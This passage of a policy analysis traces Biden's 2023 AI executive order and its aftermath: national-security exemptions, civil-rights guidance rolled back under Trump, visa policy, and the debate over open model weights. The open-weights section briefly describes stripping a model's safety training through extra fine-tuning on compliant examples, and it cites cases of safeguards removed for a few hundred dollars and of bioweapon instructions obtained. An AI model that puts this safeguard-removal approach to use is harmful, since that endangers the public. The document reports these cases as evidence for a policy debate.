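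The small number of waivers is weak evidence of good compliance, because an agency that finds a safeguard inconvenient can instead decide that the system is not high-impact. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency both reclassified systems around the deadline. Those decisions may have been correct. The two Energy systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant not normally used to make decisions about people's rights. A count of reclassified systems, with the reasons for each, would be better evidence about compliance than a count of waivers.

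Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups behind the August 2023 letter, told FedScoop that the Trump memorandum had kept many of the Biden practices. Agencies had therefore been working on them since March 2024, and Anex-Ries found it "pretty concerning" that some still could not report progress.

### The national security exemption

The exemption in section 10.1(i) covers AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal term for systems that serve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine systems such as payroll software fall outside this definition, so the Defense Department had to follow the minimum practices for them, although it did not have to list them individually.

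The ACLU wanted safeguards for the systems that the definition excludes. In its August letter, it complained that the public knew almost nothing about how intelligence agencies used AI to decide whom to watch or put on watchlists. Biden dealt with these systems separately. In section 4.8, he told his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy to prepare a National Security Memorandum on AI within 270 days. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024.

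A framework that accompanied the memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, much as M-24-10 did for civilian agencies, and it also allowed waivers. Vought later used the same term for his single category, but it is too common to prove that he took it from the framework.

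The groups got more than they would have if the security agencies had simply been exempted, but much less than they had demanded. The security agencies had rules similar to those for other agencies, but they judged their own compliance, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check. People affected by a watchlist system may never learn that it exists, so a right to notice or appeal would have been hard to apply even if Biden had granted one.

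It is uncertain whether the memorandum is still in force in December 2026. Trump did not revoke it along with the order, and a presidential memorandum does not lapse when a president leaves office. But it probably fell within the review of Biden's AI policies that Trump ordered in January 2025, and presidents can amend or replace national security directives without publishing the new text. A footnote in M-24-10 listed the planned memorandum among the policies for national security systems. The matching footnote in M-25-21 omits it and refers agencies to older policies, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, though this omission does not revoke the memorandum. If the memorandum no longer has any effect, the main limits specific to AI in these systems are department policies, which the departments can usually rewrite themselves.

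## Guidance on hiring, housing, public benefits and the workplace

OMB's safeguards covered only the federal government's own AI, but private employers, landlords, lenders and state benefits offices make most of the decisions that worried civil rights groups. Biden had much less power over them. In sections 6, 7 and 8 of the order, he mostly told agencies to explain how existing law applied to AI, and Trump's officials withdrew or undercut much of that guidance in 2025.

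### Disparate impact and Upturn's proposal

An employer who rejects people because of their race is discriminating intentionally. American law also recognizes "disparate impact", in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group far more than another without a good enough reason.

If an employer's software picks 100 of 200 white applicants (50 percent) and 30 of 100 Black applicants (30 percent) for interviews, the Black applicants' selection rate is 60 percent of the white applicants' rate. Since 1978, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign, though not as proof. The employer can defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less disparity.

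The doctrine matters for AI because software has no motive, and a company that bought it may not know why it ranks people as it does. Many complaints about biased software would fail if applicants had to prove intent to discriminate.

Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, wanted companies to look for the less discriminatory alternative themselves. In the example, the developer could train several versions of the software and find one that predicts job performance equally well but picks 90 white and 40 Black applicants. The employer would still interview 130 people, but the ratio would rise to 89 percent. A footnote in *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), Upturn's 7 August letter to Biden and Harris, cites research for the claim that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always" exists, but concludes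 only that companies will "often" be able to reduce discrimination without losing accuracy.

Upturn and four other groups asked agencies to look for ways to "encourage or require" companies to test their models regularly, and to make them search for less discriminatory ones. They wanted OMB to require such tests and searches for the government's own systems. Because a company can't compare results by race without knowing or estimating people's race, they asked agencies to help companies collect and protect that information. They also wanted a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division that would test algorithms, much as the government already sends undercover testers to landlords and lenders.

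Biden's order created no such office and did not mention less discriminatory models. OMB's 2024 memorandum did require federal agencies to compare errors across groups, which met part of the last request. For private companies, the closest provision is section 7.3(b), in which two regulators are "encouraged to consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate", to require checks of lenders' models for bias "where possible".

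### What the unions asked for

Eleven union representatives met officials at a White House listening session on 30 June 2023. According to the White House (2023), the representatives described employers using AI to track workers' pace, cut jobs and make schedules less predictable, and asked that workers take part in decisions about its use. The officials included Prabhakar and Celeste Drake of the National Economic Council. Drake had previously worked for the AFL-CIO.

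The United Steelworkers (2023) made the most specific requests, having written to Prabhakar's office two weeks earlier. They said employers should consult local unions when first considering a technology and bargain over its use, including whether managers could use its data to discipline workers. They also wanted joint safety assessments, no layoffs, and training for existing staff. One example was an ambulance company whose dispatch software routinely misjudged traffic, while crews could face discipline for taking too long.

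The AFL-CIO's public statements that summer were more general. According to the AFL-CIO, its president, Liz Shuler, called the companies' July commitments "only a first step" and called for laws, with workers taking "a leading role" in shaping them. In an August speech reported in Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023), she said everyone should share the wealth AI creates.

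Biden wrote in section 2(c) that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". This statement of principle gave nobody a new right to bargain. The National Labor Relations Act governs most private-sector bargaining, and only Congress can change it. About 6 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2023. The Communications Workers of America pointed out that workers without a union contract have "very little recourse" if they are unfairly fired because of an algorithm (CWA).

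The unions had access, and section 6 covers the main subjects of the June meeting: job losses, job quality and data about workers. But the administration had opened its own inquiry into workplace surveillance before that meeting, and Biden had long supported collective bargaining, so the unions may have reinforced these provisions more than they originated them.

Maddie Chang, a Harvard law student who analyzed the order that November, thought the prominence of workers' interests was perhaps more notable than the provisions themselves. She also described the contract the actors' union had just won through a 118-day strike, which required studios to meet with the union twice a year about generative AI. Section 6 of the order did not place any comparable requirement on employers.

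### Which clauses were commands

The table lists the main tasks in sections 6, 7 and 8 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, and shows whether Biden ordered or only encouraged each one.

| Section | Who | Force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(a) | Council of Economic Advisers; Labor | Ordered | Report on AI's effects on jobs and on help for displaced workers |
| 6(b) | Labor | Ordered | Publish best practices for employers; explain the law on paying workers whom AI monitors |
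| 7.1 | Attorney General | Ordered | Convene federal civil rights offices; report on AI in policing, bail, sentencing and prisons |
| 7.2(b) | HHS; Agriculture | Ordered | Publish a plan and guidance on AI in state and local benefits systems |
| 7.3(a) | Labor | Ordered | Publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI |
| 7.3(b) | Federal Housing Finance Agency; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Encouraged to consider | Require the firms they regulate to check lending and appraisal models for bias |
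| 7.3(c) | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Ordered | Issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements |
| 7.3(c) | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Encouraged | Issue guidance on the same subjects |
| 7.3(d) | The federal board on accessibility | Encouraged | Advise on AI that uses biometric data about people with disabilities |
| 8(a) | All independent regulators | Encouraged to consider | Use their full powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy |
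| 8(b)–(d) | HHS; Transportation; Education | Ordered | Prepare plans and advice for health care, transport and schools |
| 8(e) | Federal Communications Commission | Encouraged to consider | Act on AI in communications, including unwanted robocalls |

Some of the order's commands required little. Section 8(b)(iii), for example, directed the Secretary of HHS only to "consider appropriate actions" to help federally funded health providers understand and follow discrimination law. The Department of Labor had to publish best practices for employers, but following them was voluntary.

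### What agencies issued in 2024

On 29 April 2024, the Labor Department told federal contractors that they remained responsible for discrimination caused by software they bought, and recommended regular checks for bias. In separate guidance on pay, it warned that time monitoring software records as idle may still count as working time. In October, it published best practices advising employers to give workers and their unions real influence over AI and, where a union exists, to bargain over it in good faith. These practices were close to what the Steelworkers had asked for, but they were voluntary.

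HHS and the Agriculture Department also published their documents on benefits in April. State and local offices do much of the daily work of running programs such as Medicaid and food stamps, so OMB's rules for federal agencies did not normally apply to those offices. Biden had asked in section 7.2 for attention to wrongful denials and appeals to a human reviewer, but the resulting documents were mostly advice.

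HUD (2024) released its two guidance documents on 2 May. In the one on tenant screening, the agency warned that overbroad checks of credit, eviction and criminal records were especially likely to have an unjustified discriminatory effect, particularly if they ignored an applicant's circumstances, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024). The other covered digital platforms that determine who sees housing advertisements.

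Some regulators that Biden had only encouraged took stronger action. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. That summer, the two regulators named in section 7.3(b) joined four others in issuing a binding rule that requires lenders to have controls against discrimination in automated home valuations. A 2010 law had called for that rule, and the agencies had proposed it before Biden signed the order, so he can take little credit for it.

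### How Trump's officials withdrew the guidance

On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14173. It revoked a 1965 order by President Johnson that barred federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take affirmative steps toward equal opportunity. This removed the main legal basis for the Labor Department's AI guidance for contractors. Contractors must still obey the general employment discrimination laws and separate statutes protecting disabled workers and veterans.

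That month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also took down its May 2023 AI guidance. Upturn had quoted the guidance's warning that an employer could be liable for choosing not to use a less discriminatory algorithm.

In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. HUD told staff in a memorandum on 16 September to concentrate on the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination. HUD also rescinded any conflicting guidance, according to Beverly and Howard's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, written for the National Apartment Association. Under the memorandum, HUD will not use disparate impact as a theory of liability at all, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*.

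The next day, HUD withdrew nine documents by name, including the 2024 guidance on digital advertising. *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025) cited two of Trump's deregulation orders and did not mention Biden's AI order. The tenant-screening guidance is not among the nine, or among 13 further documents that HUD's general counsel disowned later that month (Woll, 2025, *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents*). HUD may still have rescinded it through the general language of the 16 September memorandum. Even if it did not, HUD has stopped bringing the kind of case that much of the guidance describes.

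HUD could withdraw the documents quickly because they were guidance, not regulations. Gibbs's memorandum took effect "upon receipt". HUD did not publish a notice of the withdrawals in the Federal Register until 6 April 2026, more than six months later.

The administration has since moved on to rescinding formal regulations, which will be harder for a later president to restore. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding the disparate-impact part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)). The Education Department did much the same in July for rules on schools (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)).

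Trump could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Beverly and Howard reminded landlords that tenants, states and cities can still sue. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. But a rejected tenant now has to find a lawyer or a willing state official, and may not know that software made the decision.

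### The case for withdrawing it

Gibbs argued that agencies can use guidance to "bind the regulated public without adequate accountability", since they issue it without the process a regulation requires. HUD decided to keep guidance only if a statute calls for it, it fits the law and it reduces the burden of compliance. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) added that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equality of outcome".

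The complaint about accountability is reasonable, because a landlord who fears an investigation may treat official advice as a rule. But HUD also says its guidance never bound anyone. If so, withdrawing it removed no legal duty. The change in enforcement gave landlords much more relief. Their association had long complained that ordinary practices such as occupancy limits and criminal background checks could expose landlords to claims even when they did not intend to discriminate.

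Trump's order also argued, more fundamentally, that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their results by race, which may itself be discrimination. That reasoning applies to Upturn's proposal, since a developer who picks a model for its smaller racial gap is taking race into account. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored minority candidates, but it left employers room to design a fair test before anyone takes it. Looking for a better model before using one is therefore easier to defend than replacing a model because of its results, and Upturn wanted companies to do both.

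### Colorado's law

Colorado legislators went further than Biden had. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed, with reservations, a law covering companies that made or used AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using such systems would also have had to assess their effects, tell people about them and offer an appeal. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which includes unlawful differences in "treatment or impact", closely resembles the one in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This suggests the administration's earlier work influenced the law more than the 2023 order did.

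Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and it never took effect. Trump had singled it out in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI filed a suit against the law, and the Justice Department later joined.

Upturn's research partly answers Trump's claim. If a company can find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, it can reduce discrimination without making its results less true. If no such model exists, the company may have to choose between accuracy and equality, and the administration's objection is stronger. But the Colorado law covered only unlawful differences, so it was narrower than the objection implies.

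Colorado repealed the law on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Federal officials kept criticizing the original law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still cited it. The Federal Trade Commission also warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

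Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new law's rules for 26 October 2026, but that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. Repealing a law often ends a challenge to it, but xAI could challenge the replacement.

Mills also described a Connecticut law that addresses one of the unions' concerns. Since 1 October 2026, it has required employers that give official notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. This disclosure comes after the employer has decided on the layoffs, whereas the Steelworkers had wanted a say before employers adopted the technology.

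## The decision not to restrict open model weights

In section 4.6 of the order, Biden asked the Commerce Department to study AI models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 the department advised against restricting them. Trump's officials withdrew much of Biden's guidance on hiring and housing, but they took his policy on open models further. In December 2026 American developers could still publish their models' weights.

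### Why published weights divided the coalitions

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, fix a flaw or close a customer's account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge. Publication also lets a small firm adapt the model without paying to train its own, researchers examine it directly, and a hospital use it without sending patients' records to an outside company.

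The same access lets people remove safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model a little more on examples in which it complies. On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed the order, three researchers reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one graphics chip and less than $200. Users can also trick closed models into giving dangerous answers, but the company can then change the model for everyone, whereas a developer can't recall copies of weights it has published.

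Existential-risk organizations and some security specialists worried most about that irreversibility. Alstott's proposal to make developers guard their largest models against theft would have had little point if they could publish those models anyway. Open-source advocates worried more that a few companies would control the technology. The companies split by business model. Meta earned its money from advertising and could afford to give a model away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to theirs.

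### Statements before and after the signing

| Date in 2023 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of its first Llama model, whose weights had leaked |
| 6 June | Marc Andreessen | Wanted the government to let open-source AI spread freely |
| 10 June | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University | Argued that licensing AI models would not work and would concentrate power |
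| 22 June | Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Defended open models before a House committee |
| 18 July | Meta | Published Llama 2 and said outside scrutiny would make it safer |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Told senators that existing open models posed limited risk but that much larger ones would be dangerous |
| 29 September | Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI | Argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first |
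| **30 October** | **Biden signs the order** | |
| 31 October | Mozilla and allied researchers | Argued in a joint statement that openness makes AI safer |
| Early November | Andreessen Horowitz and allied founders | Objected to the order's effect on open-source developers |
| 13 December | Researchers at Stanford and Princeton | Proposed judging open models by the risk they add |

Mozilla's statement and the investors' letter are among the best-known defenses of open models from that year, but both came too late to influence section 4.6 and could have affected only the consultation that followed.

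The two sides had already met at a closed Senate forum in Washington on 13 September. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his staff had spent $800 to strip Llama 2's safeguards and had then obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that such information was already on the internet, according to The Washington Post. To decide who was right, senators would have needed a comparison between someone using the model and someone using a search engine, but neither man offered one.

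The companies' July commitments are better evidence of the White House's early position. The pledge to protect model weights covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign it three days after publishing Llama 2. The administration had therefore accepted open publication, at least for the models that existed then, more than three months before the order.

### What section 4.6 required

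In the order's section on open model weights, titled "Soliciting Input", Biden ordered only a report. He acknowledged in the section's opening lines that publishing weights can greatly help innovation but also creates serious security risks, partly because people can remove a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. It had to ask about the risks of fine-tuning, the benefits for research, including AI safety research, and "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing both.

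The section did not restrict the publication of model weights, but it did not rule out later limits. Commerce had to include "policy and regulatory recommendations" in its report, and the separate study of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in section 4.4 had to cover the "publication" of dangerous models. Open-source advocates avoided an immediate limit, and both they and the people who wanted limits gained a formal chance to argue their case.

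Section 4.2 did not exempt open models from its reporting duties. A developer planning to publish a model above the computing threshold would have had to report its training plans and test results. It would also have had to report who possessed the weights and how it protected them, which makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also fits open models well, since it includes any model that people could "easily" modify to become dangerous, whatever its safeguards at release.

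No open model at the time came near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25, or 38 percent.

Biden may also have lacked the legal power to restrict open weights. The Defense Production Act let him collect information, but it probably did not let him stop a company from giving away its own model. The emergency powers he used for rules on cloud customers exempt "informational materials", and courts had not decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. A ban would probably have been challenged in court, and the government could easily have lost.

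### The Commerce Department's consultation

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises presidents on telecommunications policy, opened the consultation in February 2024 and received more than 300 comments in about a month. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had campaigned to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding, joined Mozilla and a group of academics in urging Commerce to protect openness. Some civil rights advocates were therefore on the same side as the open-source coalition.

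NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 30 July, assessed "marginal risk", the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools. Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes this as separating the specific risks of open weights from the risks of AI in general. For example, a model adds little risk if it gives a would-be poisoner a recipe he could find in a library, but much more if it also corrects mistakes that would have made the attempt fail.

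NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, or simply accepting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence and be able to respond quickly to specific dangers. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its main reason, that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The agency also admitted that its work offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

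This was a victory for the open-source side, but a provisional one, because NTIA's fact sheet limits the advice to "currently available systems". The Open Technology Institute still welcomed the report's broad approach, including its attention to competition and research, in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

There was little evidence of harm at the time. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The experiment tested 2023 models, and RAND did not claim that later ones would be equally harmless.

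The marginal-risk test has a weakness because each new model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every release made an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the release before it, each step would look small, but after ten releases the attacker would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A government that uses the test also has to track the total increase in risk, which is one reason the monitoring mattered as much as the advice against restrictions.

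### From permission to promotion

The Biden administration kept to this position until it left office. When Commerce announced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, it exempted published weights. Trump's AI Action Plan went further that July, calling the choice to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and seeking a "supportive environment for open models". It also gave NTIA the new task of helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

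Chinese competition had changed the debate by then. China's DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Chinese firms soon led in open models, and an American restriction would have left their models online. In October 2026 these firms supplied the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

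Restrictions on open weights still seemed possible in the summer of 2026. In June, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Khawam (2026) reported in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A developer that had already published a model's weights could not have complied with a similar order by disabling the model.

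Six weeks later, 32 companies and industry groups used Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) to warn against premature limits on open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Willison interpreted it as an attempt to prevent a ban. More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

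The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models could become single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face signed, as they might have in 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, which is more surprising because in 2023 both had asked the government to require licenses for the most capable models.

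On 4 August the White House showed technology companies its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. An exempt model might still face review after a jump in ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The exemption is understandable if open models are less capable, but it is risky because testing before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterward, which is also why the subject was controversial in 2023.

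Open models had also narrowed the gap in ability with closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published stronger evidence of danger (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). An American developer had found that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST also rated the model the most cyber-capable open one so far. The committees added that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards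 would cost a few thousand dollars, and that an attacker had breached several South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, responded by calling for an American open-weight program and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They did not propose to stop American developers from publishing weights. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported. The administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted that use. Industry was still worried, and in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group,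 asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### Argument, lobbying or thin evidence

Thin evidence best explains NTIA's 2024 recommendation against restrictions, since that is the reason NTIA gave. But the same lack of evidence could have led an official to restrict first, because the government can lift a restriction later and nobody can recall a released model. Under the marginal-risk test, the people who wanted limits had to show that open models added danger, and in 2024 they couldn't. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had argued for that test, and NTIA cited their work. Their argument is the clearest documented example of influence by any part of the open-source coalition.

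Lobbying is harder to connect to Biden's decision. Meta had access to the White House, but no public account shows that it changed section 4.6, and the most prominent venture investors protested after the signing. Lobbying probably mattered more under Trump. Sriram Krishnan, who worked on the Action Plan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had endorsed Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political committee in January 2026. That July, he indicated that he opposed a ban on Chinese models. The gift came months before the dispute, so it is weak evidence about this particular policy.

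By late 2026 the evidence of danger from open models was much stronger, yet federal policy had moved further from restricting them. Competition with China explains this better than the reasoning given in 2024. Hedlin argues that the world would be less safe if American developers stopped releasing open models, because people would download Chinese ones instead. That argument would have been weaker in 2023, when Llama 2 was the leading open model and an American rule could have covered its developer.

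## Visas for AI specialists and public computing for researchers

In section 5 of the order, Biden tried to increase American AI capacity by attracting foreign specialists and giving academic researchers more computing power. Security officials, universities and technology companies supported both aims, often as ways to stay ahead of China. Trump kept the computing program after he revoked the order, but he opposed much of the visa policy. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas.

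### Proposals before the order

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included Jason Matheny and senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report in March 2021, the commission treated the immigration of AI specialists as a matter of national security. Biden later adopted the proposals he could carry out under existing law.

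| Commission's proposal | Needed Congress? | In the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Let more AI specialists qualify for "extraordinary ability" visas | No | Review of the criteria |
| Make use of an existing rule that admits startup founders | No | Review of the rule |
| Give green cards to foreigners who earn science and technology doctorates in the US | Yes | Nothing |
| Double the number of employment-based green cards | Yes | Nothing |
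| Build a national AI research resource | Only for the full version | A pilot |

The House passed a version of the green card proposal in February 2022, but negotiators left it out of that year's CHIPS and Science Act.

The research resource was meant to help university scientists who could not afford the computing power that AI companies used. Stanford University proposed something similar around 2020, and the commission recommended a pilot that March. Congress then ordered a task force to design the resource. In January 2023 the task force published a six-year, $2.6 billion plan.

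Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task ...". This is some of the best evidence of influence in the order, because the text names the source of the idea. But the task force included government officials, so outsiders can't take all the credit.

Other supporters spoke up too late to have much influence. On 18 October, 12 days before the signing, Watney (2023) told a House committee in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that the resource would give academics computing power otherwise available only to large companies. Watney, who runs the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, noted that the committee was already considering the idea.

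### What Biden's officials changed on visas

Section 5.1 lists many instructions, which GovInfo publishes in full. Several only required an official to consider a change, but the State Department acted on some of those.

| Subject | Force | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster processing and enough interview appointments for AI specialists | Ordered | Work under way |
| The list of countries and skills that obliges some exchange visitors to go home for two years | Consider | State removed more than 30 countries, including China and India, in December 2024 |
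| Visa renewal inside the United States | Consider | A pilot for up to 20,000 workers in early 2024, but no permanent program |
| Extraordinary-ability visas and related green cards | Ordered to review | New guidance on what evidence counts |
| The H-1B visa for skilled workers | Ordered to continue an overhaul | Two final rules, in February and December 2024 |
| Schedule A, a list of occupations short of American workers | Ordered to ask for public comment | Comments collected; list unchanged |

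The H-1B is the main visa American companies use to hire foreign professionals. Congress limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, and the government holds a lottery when they ask for more. Some employers had been improving a worker's odds by having several companies register the same person. The February 2024 rule gave each person one chance, and registrations fell from about 781,000 in 2023 to 480,000 in 2024. The December rule made it easier for startup founders to sponsor themselves through their own companies and for nonprofit research organizations to qualify for an exemption from the annual limit.

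Biden's order was only partly responsible for these rules. The Department of Homeland Security had proposed both changes on 23 October 2023, a week before Biden signed the order, in which he told the department to "continue" that work. Officials had announced the visa-renewal pilot even earlier, in June 2023.

The same is true of the extraordinary-ability categories. The O-1A, a temporary visa for people at the top of their field, has no annual limit. Officials had explained in January 2022 how scientists and engineers could qualify, and petitions in those fields rose by almost 30 percent that fiscal year. The guidance issued under the order built on the 2022 explanation and gave examples from critical technologies such as AI.

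Expanding Schedule A was potentially the more important reform. Before sponsoring someone for a green card, an employer normally has to advertise the job and show that no qualified American wants it, which could take more than a year. Employers can skip that test for occupations on Schedule A, mainly nursing and physical therapy, and for people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts. Adding AI engineers would have saved their employers a lot of time but removed a protection for American workers. Biden ordered only a request for comments, and the Labor Department had not proposed any additions when he left office.

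The White House devoted one sentence to visas in its October 2024 list of the order's achievements. It cited clearer O-1 and H-1B rules and work on faster processing, but did not say how many specialists had come as a result. None of the changes could raise the limits on H-1B visas or green cards, so they probably had little effect on the total supply of AI specialists.

### The $100,000 fee

Trump's revocation of the order left the finished H-1B rules in force, including the December rule, which had taken effect three days earlier. But his administration soon made it harder for foreign specialists to enter the country by other means. In May 2025 it paused new student visa interviews for several weeks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields.

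Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee on 19 September 2025. Employers had been paying roughly $2,000 to $5,000 per visa, according to Pavithran (2026), *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, so the new fee was at least 20 times as high. It applied to new petitions filed from 21 September, including those in the 2026 lottery, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025).

Officials narrowed the fee a month later. It mainly covers workers who are abroad and have no valid H-1B visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. A foreign student who finishes a doctorate at an American university and takes a job without leaving the country is generally exempt. The government can waive the fee in the national interest, but under its guidance such cases must be "extraordinarily rare".

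The fee is therefore a smaller obstacle to leading AI companies than it first appears. Many of their foreign recruits already study or work in the United States, and a company that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford it. The fee is a much larger obstacle for a university hiring a young scientist from abroad. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reported a 92 percent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, the employers Trump's supporters complained about most. That figure is weak evidence of the fee's effect on AI research, and part of the fall may be due to the administration's change to the lottery, which favored better-paid workers.

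Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | A judge in Washington, D.C. rules against the US Chamber of Commerce, finding that the president's power to restrict entry covers the fee |
| 8 June 2026 | A judge in Massachusetts rules for 20 states, finding that the fee is a tax Congress did not authorize |
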